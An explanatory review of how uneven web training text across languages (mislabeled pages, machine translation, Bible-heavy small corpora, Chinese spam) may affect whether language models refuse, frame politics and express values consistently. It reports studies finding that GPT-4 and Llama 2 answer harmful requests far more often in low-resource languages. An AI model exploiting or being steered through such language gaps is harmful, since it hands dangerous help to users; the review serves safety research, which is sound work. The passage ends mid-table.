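# Uneven training text across languages and the consistency of language models' values

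## How language models learn from web text, and what consistency across languages means

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of existing writing, most of it web pages. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline requests that could do harm. The amount of text on the web varies greatly between languages. W3Techs (2026), a service that surveys web technology, finds English on 49.7 percent of the websites whose language it can determine, Spanish on 6.1 percent and German on 6.0 percent. Most of the more than 7,000 living languages have almost no text online.

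The same language model may answer one user in English and another in Hausa. The prompt language is the language the user writes in, and cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives equivalent answers to the same request in different prompt languages. Whether uneven training text makes those answers diverge depends on how the text reaches the model.

### From a web page to a base model

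A Swahili news page usually enters the process through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of public web pages (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Before training, developers turn the raw archive into a web corpus, a cleaned collection of pages sorted by language. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) documents each step for a public corpus of more than 1,000 languages.

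A blocklist first removes adult sites, and a program extracts the text from each page's code. A small classifier then guesses the page's language from short runs of characters and gives a confidence score. If the classifier has no label for a language, pages in that language are either dropped or mislabeled. Common Crawl's detector can identify 160 languages, while the one used for FineWeb2 has about 1,880 labels. FineWeb2 keeps a page if its score is above a threshold set separately for each language. The threshold is one standard deviation below that language's median score, but always between 0.3 and 0.9.

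Small languages fare badly here because even a tiny share of a large language's pages can outnumber all the pages in a small one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier mistakes one page in a thousand of a large language for a small neighbouring one. If the crawl holds ten million pages in the large language and a thousand in the small one, the small language's corpus receives ten thousand wrong pages and at most a thousand right ones. About 91 percent of that corpus is then in the wrong language, even though the classifier is 99.9 percent accurate on the large language.

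Next, deduplication software groups near-identical pages, such as copies of a wire story on forty sites, and keeps one from each group. Quality filters, which are rules or classifiers, then discard pages that look like menus, gibberish or endless repetition. Finally, FineWeb2 repeats some of the remaining documents up to ten times, giving the most weight to pages from duplicate groups that mostly passed the filters.

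The remaining text goes into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, over trillions of tokens, to predict each token from the ones before it. Barolo notes that text in languages other than English tends to break into more tokens for the same meaning, which makes models less efficient and less reliable in those languages.

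Training on web text produces a base model, which does little except continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, and eventually plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar.

### Post-training, and why so much of it is in English

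Post-training turns this text-continuing model into an assistant. It normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people or other models write sample requests with good replies, and the model is trained to reproduce the replies. Next comes preference training, in which annotators compare several replies to the same request and mark the better ones. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a separate model that scores replies, and then train the assistant to produce replies that score higher. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to reduce harmful replies. It can use both methods, with refusals among the sample replies and higher scores for safe answers.

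Few developers publish the whole training sequence, but the Swiss universities behind Apertus, a pair of fully open models, did. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes pretraining on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of the text outside English. In preference training, the model generated ten reference replies to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. Each candidate reply then earned a reward equal to the share of those ten whose scores it matched or beat, and training pushed the model towards replies that ranked high. Post-training covered 149 languages, which is a lot by the standards of the field, but more than 1,600 others appeared only in the web text used for pretraining.

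English dominates this stage partly because the ready-made material is in English. Licences narrow the choice further. Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) assembled supervised examples in five European languages for *Multi-SFT*. They rejected 45 of 59 candidate datasets over licensing or provenance, often because a commercial model had written the replies and its terms forbid using them to train a competitor. They had to translate or regenerate much of the rest. The three safety sets contribute 5,414 of the final 502,818 examples, or about 1 percent.

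Preference data is even harder to transfer between languages. Developers can translate English comparisons, which carries over their errors, or they can use a reward model trained in one language to score replies in another. *CM-Align* (2025) argues that both methods produce unfaithful scores. Hiring native annotators avoids the problem, but few projects pay for this in smaller languages.

Training only on English works up to a point, because skills learned in one language partly carry over to others, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much developers lose by relying on this transfer. Across 220 training runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters, adding one other language usually beat training on English alone. It did so in 74 percent of comparisons even when the test language was absent from the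 training data. The tasks were school mathematics and calls to software tools, so the result is only indirect evidence about refusals or values.

### How English-centred safety research is

The research that ought to catch failures of safety training is also skewed toward English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main family of computational linguistics conferences between 2020 and 2024. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the next most common language. English-only papers outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, and 50.6 percent of them did not identify English as the language studied. Of 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than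 one. The survey covers one family of conferences and stops at 2024, so it may well miss newer work.

Safety datasets are also mostly in English. Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of 144 were exclusively English, a figure that *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) repeats. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) examined multilingual safety datasets across 43 papers. Together these datasets cover 111 languages, but 89.7 percent of the datasets include a language from the highest class on a six-step scale of digital resources, and 7.7 percent include one from the lowest.

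A language may be listed as covered even when there is little data for it. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. A developer who trains and tests on such datasets could report good Swahili results without trying any natively written prompts about suicide.

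### Four properties that go by the name of data quality

"Data quality" covers four things that can vary separately: amount, noise, topic skew and control. A low-resource language has little digital text available for training, however many people speak it. Noise is text in the wrong language, garbled text, spam and bad machine translation. Topic skew means that a few kinds of writing dominate a corpus, as scripture does in many small languages. Control concerns who writes or approves the text. The clearest example is state-coordinated media, which is news that a government scripts or curates.

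Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, has about 60,000 speakers and very little text. The Apertus team nevertheless built a set of 46,923 Romansh examples for post-training and filtered it for quality, so the noise is low, but the set is narrow. It consists of dictionary translations, sentence translations and exercises in telling the regional varieties apart, which give a model little to go on when somebody asks in Romansh about abortion or immigration.

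A language can have billions of clean web pages on every subject while one ministry drafts most of its political reporting. A filter built to catch gibberish will let the ministry's prose through because it is grammatical and well edited. Crawling more pages won't help if they reprint the same reports.

### Refusal, political framing and value expression

Refusal is the easiest behaviour to count. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and it is informative only when researchers report it separately for harmful and harmless requests. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal. In a second language, a model's refusals can be weaker, so that it helps with a harmful request it would decline in English. The model may also refuse requests about different subjects, or refuse less reliably because it misreads the request or replies in broken sentences that a grader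 must still classify as refusal or compliance. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for treating safety as a yes-or-no refusal judged from free text, because grammatical errors in poorly supported languages make refusals harder to count accurately.

A model's political framing is the side it favours and the facts and wording it chooses when it writes about a political matter. A model might call the same military operation a liberation in one language and an invasion in another, which is a difference in framing. It might instead give a weaker account that omits the contested facts, or be unreliable, favouring a different side each time the user asks.

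Value expression is the moral or social priorities that show in a model's answers, such as whether duty to parents outweighs a career abroad. The values expressed would really differ between two languages if the model consistently favored family in one and the individual in the other. If it answered "it depends" in one language, it would be expressing the value more weakly there, and if its answer flipped when the options were reordered, the expression would be unreliable.

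The line between political or moral questions and other questions is uncertain. Apertus's developers used a classifier to pick out prompts whose answers depend on ideological commitments, then added more from two other collections. This gave them 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537 ordinary ones. When volunteers labelled a sample, they all agreed on only 52 percent of the items. The developers then scored replies to the controversial prompts against a charter of Swiss constitutional principles and used the ordinary reward model to score the rest. So the values a model expresses may come from a deliberate choice in post-training, whatever its web corpus contained.

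### A worked example of consistency

Suppose a model answers yes or no to 100 statements about social values, first in English and then in a second language. The numbers are invented. It says yes to 80 statements in English and 70 in the second language, and it gives the same answer in both languages to 74. It therefore says yes in both languages to 62 statements, no in both to 12, yes only in English to 18, and yes only in the second language to 8.

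| | Second language: yes | Second language: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: yes | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| English: no | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The yes rates differ by 10 points, while 26 individual answers changed. Comparing averages alone would hide more than half of the movement.

The 74 percent agreement should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If two unrelated sets of answers had yes rates of 80 and 70 percent, both answers to a statement would be yes with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and both no with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so chance agreement is 0.62. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.12 / 0.38, or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Because the yes rates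 differ, the answers can agree on at most 90 percent of the statements, which caps kappa at about 0.74.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all answers fall on one side. If the model said yes to 95 of 100 statements in each language and the answers agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.905 and kappa slightly below zero. Baiamonte and colleagues had this problem when comparing their annotators and switched to a measure by the statistician Kilem Gwet, which estimates chance agreement differently and would give about 0.89 here. Two papers can therefore report very different consistency from similar answers. None of these figures shows whether an answer changed because the model expressed a different value or because it misunderstood the question, and a model may also give different answers when asked the same question twice in English.

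### The question and four answers to it

Training text differs across languages in amount, noise, topic skew and control, and these differences may cause models to refuse less, frame politics differently or express other values in some languages. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and attribute the safety gap between languages to a combination of causes: uneven pretraining coverage, too little native preference data, poor transfer of safety training and evaluation that ignores local culture. Researchers disagree about which of these matters most, especially where politics and values are involved.

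- Thin training text limits what safety training can do, because a model with a poor grasp of a language cannot reliably recognise a harmful request in it.
- Safety training, not web text, decides what a model refuses, so the gap follows the languages that developers chose to cover in post-training.
- Who controls the text matters more than how clean it is, at least for politics, since fluent and plentiful state-coordinated media can shape a model's account of events.
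- A model holds much the same set of opinions in every language, and most of the apparent differences come from translation, unstable answers or the design of the test.

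## What the training text contains in different languages

Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how the text differs between languages, which outsiders can check only in public corpora. The most obvious difference is the amount of text. Penedo and colleagues count 589 billion words of Russian, 262 billion of German, 14.8 billion of Slovak and 0.57 billion of Swahili in FineWeb2, a corpus that excludes English. That is about a thousand Russian words for every Swahili one. FineWeb2 groups its text into 1,868 pairings of a language with a script, and most of them are tiny. Only 203 have 10,000 documents or more, while 642 have a hundred or fewer.

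Word counts can be misleading. Middle High German went out of use around 1500, but the same list shows 506 million words of it, almost as many as of Swahili. Mislabelled pages are a likely reason, but confirming this would require reading a sample.

### Noise: the 2021 audit

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, had 51 volunteers read samples from 205 corpora, each of them one language's portion of one of five public datasets. Two of the datasets, OSCAR and mC4, hold ordinary web text of the kind developers use for pretraining. The other three hold pairs of sentences that are supposed to be translations of each other. Between them, the volunteers could read about 70 languages well, and they used dictionaries and web searches for the rest. They took 100 random lines from each corpus (fewer where the corpus was smaller) and marked each line as correct, in the wrong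 language, or not language at all. They could also mark a sentence pair as a wrong translation. The volunteers were told to be forgiving, so the results tend to overstate the quality of the text.

Fifteen of the 205 corpora had no correct lines in the sample, and in 87, fewer than half the sampled lines were correct. Most of these were translation datasets, where a mismatched pair counts as an error. Of the 99 corpora of ordinary web text, 20 had fewer than half their sampled lines correct, and 7 had none correct.

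| Dataset | Type of text | Correct lines, all languages counted equally | Correct lines, languages weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | sentence pairs | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | sentence pairs | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | sentence pairs | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | web text | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | web text | 72% | 93% |

The difference between the last two columns helps explain why the problem had gone largely unreported. English makes up 43 percent of the sentences in OSCAR and 36 percent in mC4. More than 63 percent of the sentences in mC4 are in one of eight large languages whose text is nearly perfect. Developers had also tuned and tested their crawling tools mainly on large languages.

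Some of the worst corpora contained a lot of text in languages for which the classifier had no label. Much of mC4's Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, was Kinyarwanda, from Rwanda, and much of its Hawaiian was Twi, from Ghana. Corpora for languages written in a script other than their usual one were especially bad. In CCAligned, all of the sampled Urdu in its usual script was correct, but almost none of the sampled Urdu in Latin letters was. mC4's "Japanese in Latin letters" contained Spanish, French, English and Portuguese. A sixth dataset, JW300, came from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses and had 48 corpora labelled as sign languages. The one for Zambian Sign Language consisted of English sentences paired with copies of themselves. The source pages had probably included videos with a sign-language interpreter.

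These figures are rough because one person judged each line, often without speaking the language. The team also deliberately included the smallest corpora, so 87 out of 205 is not an estimate for languages in general. The datasets are also old. The audit's most durable finding may be that cleaning removes good text along with the noise. When the team ran a stronger language classifier over the noisy parts of CCAligned, the median share of correct lines rose from 13.8 to 43.9 percent, but the filter also discarded most of the good text. The Lingala text went from 8 to 80 percent correct but shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000. In a small language, a developer can often reduce noise only by accepting less text.

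### Newer checks on language labels

Labelling tools have improved since then, although less than their published scores suggest. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had more than eighty contributors mark the language of web text line by line, producing 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties. They then tested eight labelling tools on these lines and on older test sets, using the standard F1 score, which combines how much of a language's text a tool finds with how often its label is right, up to a maximum of 100. An earlier version of one tool, GlotLID, sorts the pages in FineWeb2. The version they tested scored 96.5 on a clean set of professional translations and 68.6 on the web lines, counting only languages it has labels for. CLD2 scored highest on the web lines, at 79.3, but it covers fewer languages.

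One cause is that the tools were trained on a narrow range of text. For most small languages, the only labelled examples are religious, so a tool trained on a language only through the Bible must recognise it in a football forum. Some older test sets also consist of Bible verses, so a tool can score well on them because they resemble its training data. The tools may perform worse than the new scores indicate, because Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used three existing tools, including GlotLID, to find pages for the contributors to mark. Pages that all three tools missed had little chance of entering the test.

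In a smaller check for FineWeb2, native speakers labelled 2,000 documents in each of three languages, before and after a filter that discards pages containing none of a language's distinctive words. The share of documents in the correct language rose from 69 to 95 percent for Bavarian, from 2 to 27 percent for Gilaki, which is spoken in northern Iran, and from 2 to 4 percent for Moroccan Arabic. FineWeb2 lists 2.4 million documents as Moroccan Arabic. If the sampled rate holds throughout, about 98,000 of them are in that language.

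Penedo and colleagues also describe an error they caught before release. They had collected two terabytes of text labelled as Dagbani, a language with around a million speakers and very little presence online, and nearly all of it was in English and German. A filter should have removed any page without common Dagbani words, but it let most of these pages through because its list of those words included English ones. The list came from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors paste in English articles to translate later. After the developers cleaned the Wikipedia text and rebuilt the list, the filter removed more than 99 percent of the supposed Dagbani. They noticed the error because the total was absurdly large, and a similar error that only doubled a corpus would be much easier to miss.

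### Machine-translated text

A machine may have produced a page even when the page is in the right language. Kreutzer and colleagues did not estimate how much of their text was machine-made. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) indirectly estimates how much web text is, by counting how many languages each sentence appears in.

Thompson and colleagues started from ccMatrix, a public collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs taken from Common Crawl. The software used to build it turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar numbers in any language, and then pairs the closest ones. Thompson and colleagues merged pairs that shared a sentence into groups. For example, if "hello" is paired with Spanish "hola" and also with Portuguese "olá", the three form one group. After removing duplicates,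 they had 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, in 2.2 billion groups.

Paying people to translate a page into ten languages is expensive, while software does it almost for free, so sentences that exist in many languages should be mostly machine translations. If so, translation quality should fall as the number of languages grows. The researchers tested this by using a model trained on human ratings of translations to score a million sentence pairs for each of eight language combinations. The average score fell from 74.5 for sentences that exist in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more. It fell in all eight combinations, and comparing only sentences of similar length did not remove the difference.

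Small languages contain far more of these heavily translated sentences. Among sentences with any translation at all, the average group size was 4.0 in the ten largest languages and 8.6 in the ten smallest. Most translated text in small languages therefore probably came from machines. The machine-translated share of all their text is less certain, because the researchers had total sentence counts only for the 54 largest languages (9.4 percent of English sentences had a translation, and 17.5 percent of French ones). For the other 36, their conclusion that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text is an extrapolation.

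The translated material would be a poor selection of text even if the translations were perfect. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences from the collection by topic. "Conversation and opinion" made up 22.5 percent of the sentences that exist in two languages and 40.1 percent of those in eight or more, while news fell from 12.2 to 9.5 percent and law and government from 7.2 to 4.8. The heavily translated sentences were also shorter, averaging 60 characters against 104. Of a hundred opinion sentences traced to their sources, most came from articles that take no expertise to write, on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work, tips for new boat owners, or deciding to be happy. The articles had apparently been written in English to earn advertising money and then translated in bulk.

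A small language's corpus may thus be full of opinions first written in English. If this affects a model's values, it might make the model's answers in that language more like its English ones. This is a conjecture, since Thompson and colleagues did not train any models, but it shows why poor text would not necessarily make a model behave less like it does in English.

The study covers only languages that translation software supports, and its pages date from 2017 to 2020, before anyone could cheaply generate whole articles. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) examined a corpus that includes later pages. They gave a language model search tools, limited how much it could read, and asked it to look for systematic defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which has 26.5 million documents. In each of three runs, which cost under three dollars apiece, the model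 found the same network of machine-generated pages on free hosting sites. The network accounts for 5.3 percent of the documents but 12.3 percent of the words, because its pages are long. It is nearly absent before 2022, and at its peak it supplied 38.7 percent of the Slovak pages in one 2023 crawl.

A native speaker then read samples without knowing their source and judged 74 percent of the network's pages defective, compared with 8 percent of ordinary pages. These rates are approximate because the speaker labelled only 19 network pages and 25 ordinary ones. Pages that were in Czech or mixed Czech with Slovak, the expected error in a Slovak corpus, made up well under 1 percent of the text. Fluent junk may therefore be a bigger problem than wrong labels in a mid-sized language. FineWeb2's filters had passed all of the network's pages, and stricter settings would still have passed 87 percent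 of them.

### Scripture and encyclopedias

Many of the smallest corpora are in the right language and free of spam but cover very few topics. Penedo and colleagues looked through the data for more than 500 languages, listed the websites that recur most often across small languages, and marked those belonging to Bible publishers, churches or Wikipedia. These sites supply over half the documents in 1,320 of the 1,868 language-script pairings, or about 70 percent. The Bible accounts for most of this, and Wikipedia dominates in only a few pairings.

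Missionary organisations have translated scripture into languages in which little else is online, so part of the skew towards religious text comes from the web itself. The labelling tool, GlotLID, probably adds to it, because its training data for many small languages was mainly Bible text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that it tends to pick out religious pages when sorting the general web. A Gilaki recipe or a Dagbani news bulletin may be in the crawl but never reach that language's corpus because it doesn't resemble Bible text closely enough.

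The 70 percent figure is a share of corpora, not of speakers or words, so a corpus of twelve documents counts as much as the Russian one. A developer who sets a minimum corpus size would drop hundreds of these languages. The method also identifies pages by web address, so it usually misses a sermon on a general blogging site. The figure describes the most extreme cases, where nearly all the text available in a language might be scripture. The corpus for such a language has no newspapers, no arguments about elections and hardly any everyday conversation. Post-training rarely fills the gap, since it covers far fewer languages. A count of websites cannot show whether so much scripture changes the values a model expresses.

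### Spam in Chinese web text

Chinese has none of these shortages. FineWeb2 holds 544 billion words of Mandarin, second only to Russian. The problem with Chinese text is spam. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 public corpora and in six yearly snapshots of Common Crawl. The team looked for phrases repeated within each corpus rather than known spam words, because adult and gambling sites keep changing their vocabulary.

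They first take a small sample, because a corpus of a terabyte or more would take months to process. In one test, a sample of 0.25 percent recovered 77 percent of the tokens that the full text yields and gave the proportions of spam with a relative error of about 4 percent.

Next, they train a tokenizer on the sample by byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts from the smallest units of text, merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, then recounts and repeats until the vocabulary is full. The four characters for "watch online" become a single token only if the corpus repeats that phrase very often, so the long tokens amount to a list of the corpus's stock phrases. A further pass counts how often each one occurs.

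Many of these phrases look innocent. "Old driver" is slang for someone who shares pornography, and "Venetian" usually refers to a casino. The team therefore has a language model use web search results for each token to sort it into normal content or one of five "polluted" categories: adult content, gambling, gaming, online video, and phrases that make no sense on their own. Its labels matched those of human experts on 97 percent of test cases. The team then adds up the occurrences of all the tokens in each category and divides each sum by the total.

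The polluted share ranges from 83.38 percent in OSCAR, which is close to raw crawl, to 0.50 percent in WuDao, a corpus built by a research institute in Beijing. In mC4 it is 25.41 percent. The five corpora below 1 percent are all Chinese-made and used selected sources or heavier filtering. The share has risen and fallen in Common Crawl, the source of many of these corpora.

| Common Crawl snapshot | Polluted share of long Chinese tokens | Of which adult content | Of which gambling |
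|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35.35% | 24.73% | 5.31% |
| 2022 | 61.87% | 54.53% | 1.05% |
| 2023 | 62.90% | 55.86% | 0.54% |
| 2024 | 34.83% | 28.01% | 1.48% |
| 2025 | 38.01% | 30.53% | 0.74% |
| 2026 | 79.52% | 68.72% | 0.21% |

These percentages are shares of tokens with three or more Chinese characters, not of documents or all text. Most everyday Chinese words have one or two characters, so ordinary prose produces few of these long tokens, while spam produces many because it repeats the same phrases. An earlier paper from the same group, *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), measured polluted tokens in mC4 against all Chinese text and found 2.14 percent, roughly a twelfth of the later figure. The two papers used different samples, so the denominator may not explain the whole difference. The earlier paper also describes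 a page in mC4 that is neither entirely spam nor clean. It is a mostly normal news page with gambling phrases packed into its top and bottom, one of them 67 times.

The categories are also broad enough that "watch online" and *Honor of Kings*, a popular mobile game, both count as pollution. This breadth hardly matters in the 2026 snapshot, because adult content alone makes up 69 percent of the long tokens. Misclassified tokens also make little difference, since introducing errors at the classifier's known rate changed no year's total by more than 1.6 points. However, each year's figure comes from a single February crawl, so the fall in 2024 and the jump in 2026 could partly reflect which sites the crawler visited that month.

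The same procedure found 76,404 polluted tokens in Chinese and 413 in English, but the English count is so low only because English tokens are mostly single words. "Free", "online" and "casino", for example, are separate tokens, and the first two are harmless. The method does not work for English, and nobody has produced comparable figures, so these counts do not show that Chinese web text is more polluted than English.

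OSCAR did best of the five datasets in Kreutzer's audit and worst of the eleven here. The two comparisons used releases several years apart, and they also tested for different things. Kreutzer's volunteers checked whether each line was in the right language, so pornography written in Chinese would pass as Chinese text. Calling a corpus clean or noisy therefore means little without saying which defect was checked.

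### Inferring training data from a vocabulary

Companies such as OpenAI don't publish their training text, but they publish their tokenizers, which developers need to count tokens. A tokenizer's vocabulary reflects the text it was built from. A long phrase becomes a token only if it is frequent in that text, and tokens are numbered in the order they were merged, so a low number indicates a common token.

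When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, Chinese speakers noticed that many of the longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary were advertisements for pornography and gambling. Zhang and colleagues had six experts classify its more than 1,600 Chinese tokens of three or more characters. The experts judged 773 (46.6 percent) to be polluted, and more than half of those concerned gambling. OpenAI kept the same vocabulary in later models up to at least GPT-5. The polluted share was 1 percent in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.17 percent in that of DeepSeek's. It was zero in GPT-4's older vocabulary, but that is weaker evidence of clean data than it appears, because a vocabulary with few long Chinese tokens can contain little spam. Llama 3's vocabulary, for example, has only about a hundred such tokens.

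The researchers used Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, to estimate the amount of text from a token's number. They trained tokenizers on four public corpora and fitted a curve of the form F(i) = e^a · i^b, where F is the frequency of the token numbered i and b is negative. This curve is a falling straight line on a logarithmic scale. They fitted one line through the middle of the data and two more as upper and lower limits. On mC4, the middle line gave a polluted share of 3.13 percent, which is the right order of magnitude but nearly half again as high as the 2.14 percent found by a direct count.

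Their main example is the name of a Japanese adult-film actress, which is token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. The curve gives the name's share of the text as 0.000085 percent. On web pages that mention her, its share is about 0.017 percent. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that such pages make up about 0.5 percent of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. To check this, the team mixed similar pages into the Pile, a public corpus, at a rate of 0.5 percent and trained a new tokenizer. The name became token 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o's vocabulary. But the Pile is mostly English, so 0.5 percent of it is not equivalent to 0.5 percent of a Chinese corpus, and only OpenAI could confirm the estimate.

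The text used to build a tokenizer may differ from the text used to train the model, because developers can build the vocabulary from a rough sample and filter the training data afterwards. GPT-4o's behaviour fits this possibility. When asked to repeat a token, it succeeded with 96 percent of normal Chinese tokens but only 54 percent of polluted ones, which could mean that the polluted tokens were rare in its training data. Zhang and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the spam was present in pretraining but absent from post-training. The repetition test cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The vocabulary is therefore good evidence that the company handled spam-filled Chinese text at some stage, but not of how much the finished model learned from it.

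### What audits leave open

The same uncertainty applies to closed models in every language. Their developers rarely disclose which corpora they start from, how they filter them, what they buy from publishers or how heavily they weight each language. Those choices can affect the training text more than the condition of the raw web does. ChineseWebText, one of the eleven corpora in the Chinese audit, also has a stricter selection released by its developers, in which the polluted share falls from 2.35 to 0.50 percent. The training corpora of a few open models are known. Google trained mT5 on mC4, and the BigScience project trained BLOOM on the ROOTS corpus. For the most widely used models, an audit of public text shows only what was available for training.

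Some properties are also much easier to audit than others. A speaker can spot the wrong language in seconds, and a script can count Bible sites, but none of these audits recorded who controlled the text. CulturaX, a multilingual corpus, has a fairly low spam count in Chinese, at 3.36 percent, but researchers have found state-coordinated media in the corpus.

Among these audits, the one by Kreutzer and colleagues comes closest to linking training text with model behaviour. It compared text and translation quality across 21 languages, using a translation model trained on two of the audited datasets and similar data. Translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct lines, 0.66 with the amount of text, and 0.73 with their product, which is the expected number of good sentences. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two orderings match exactly. Amount and noise both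 seem to matter for translation, and amount somewhat more. But small languages differ from large ones in many ways besides their text, and a model that translates badly might still refuse the right requests. Testing that requires either a model whose training text is public or an experiment in which researchers change the text, train again and compare the answers.

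## The view that thin training text limits what safety training can do

A model must recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it. During pretraining it sees thousands of English wordings of similar requests and learns to represent them in similar ways. Safety training can then succeed with a modest set of examples, because a refusal learned for a few wordings generalises to the rest. In Kamba, a Kenyan language with very little text online, the model may have learned some words without learning which sentences express the same request. Safety examples in Kamba might then teach it to refuse those exact sentences, or to refuse everything in Kamba, but not to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

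If this account is right, safety examples should have little effect in a language with little training text, even when the examples are written in that language. The same examples should begin to work once developers add ordinary text in the language to pretraining.

Models' ability in a language does seem to depend on the amount of training text. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares how well models classify and translate text in African languages with how much data each language has. Models do better in Zulu and Hausa than in Wolof, which has less data. Most of the evidence that refusal also depends on the amount of text comes from *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-4 and Llama 2, models that are now several generations old.

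### GPT-4 in eighteen languages

Shen and colleagues put the same harmful requests to GPT-4 in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages. Software translated the requests, then translated the replies back into English. GPT-4 itself sorted the replies into three groups: harmful if the reply went along with the request, harmless if it refused, and irrelevant if it was nonsense or missed the point. The team then calculated two rates:

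- harmful rate = harmful replies / (harmful replies + refusals)
- following rate = 1 − (irrelevant replies / all replies)

The harmful rate is the share of relevant replies that were harmful, not the share of all requests that got a harmful answer. Igbo, for example, has a following rate of 72 percent and a harmful rate of 38 percent. Out of 100 replies in Igbo, 28 were therefore irrelevant, about 27 were harmful (38 percent of 72), and about 45 were refusals.

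In the high-resource languages, harmful rates were 0 to 2 percent and following rates were 98 to 100 percent. In the low-resource languages, harmful rates ranged from 25 percent in Mongolian to 38 percent in Igbo, and following rates from 65 percent in Kamba to 82 percent in Armenian. The paper's introduction gives a harmful rate of 35 percent for low-resource languages, but the nine listed rates average 30 percent. Harmful replies made up an average of 22 percent of all replies in these languages.

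The gap is large on any of these measures, but its size doesn't show what caused it. OpenAI has not disclosed how much Igbo text it used in GPT-4's pretraining or safety training, and it may well have used very little in both.

### Llama 2 before and after safety training

To look for the cause, the team experimented on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, whose base model Meta had released. They machine-translated a public English dataset of harmful prompts and replies into nine other languages and fine-tuned the base model on all ten versions. They also trained a reward model on translated comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher. Finally, they tested Meta's own chat version, which had gone through much more extensive post-training.

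The last two columns below combine the published rates for each language and then average them.

| Version of Llama 2 | Languages | Harmful rate | Following rate | Harmful, of all replies | Refused, of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | high-resource | 77.4% | 33.0% | 25% | 8% |
| Base model | low-resource | 80.4% | 24.8% | 20% | 5% |
| Fine-tuned | high-resource | 57.4% | 37.8% | 22% | 16% |
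| Fine-tuned | low-resource | 70.6% | 28.2% | 20% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | high-resource | 66.0% | 33.8% | 22% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | low-resource | 78.0% | 23.6% | 18% | 5% |
| Meta's chat version | high-resource | 35.6% | 90.8% | 32% | 58% |
| Meta's chat version | low-resource | 57.0% | 36.8% | 21% | 16% |

Shen and colleagues found that the base model gives harmful responses at nearly the same rate in high-resource and low-resource languages, so the gap appears only with safety training. A shortage of safety examples in some languages can't explain the gap, because every language had the same examples. They therefore argue that pretraining gave the model too little knowledge of the low-resource languages for the examples to work.

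Fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource group and 9.8 in the low-resource group. The paper gives the first figure as 23.0, apparently because the subtraction started from the low-resource baseline of 80.4. The same error adds 3 points to each of the other two high-resource improvements.

The reward model seems to show how thin training text limits safety training. Given two replies, it picked the better one 63.3 percent of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4 percent of the time, about chance, in low-resource languages. Reinforcement learning cannot teach a model to refuse if the scores are random. But random scores do not fully explain the results. When the team applied reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model, the harmful rate rose from 70.6 to 78.0 percent in low-resource languages and also from 57.4 to 66.0 percent in high-resource languages,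 where the reward model did better than chance.

The most direct evidence comes from fine-tuning on one language at a time. The table gives harmful rates in percent.

| Test language | Base model | Tuned on all ten | Tuned on English only | Tuned on Kamba only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
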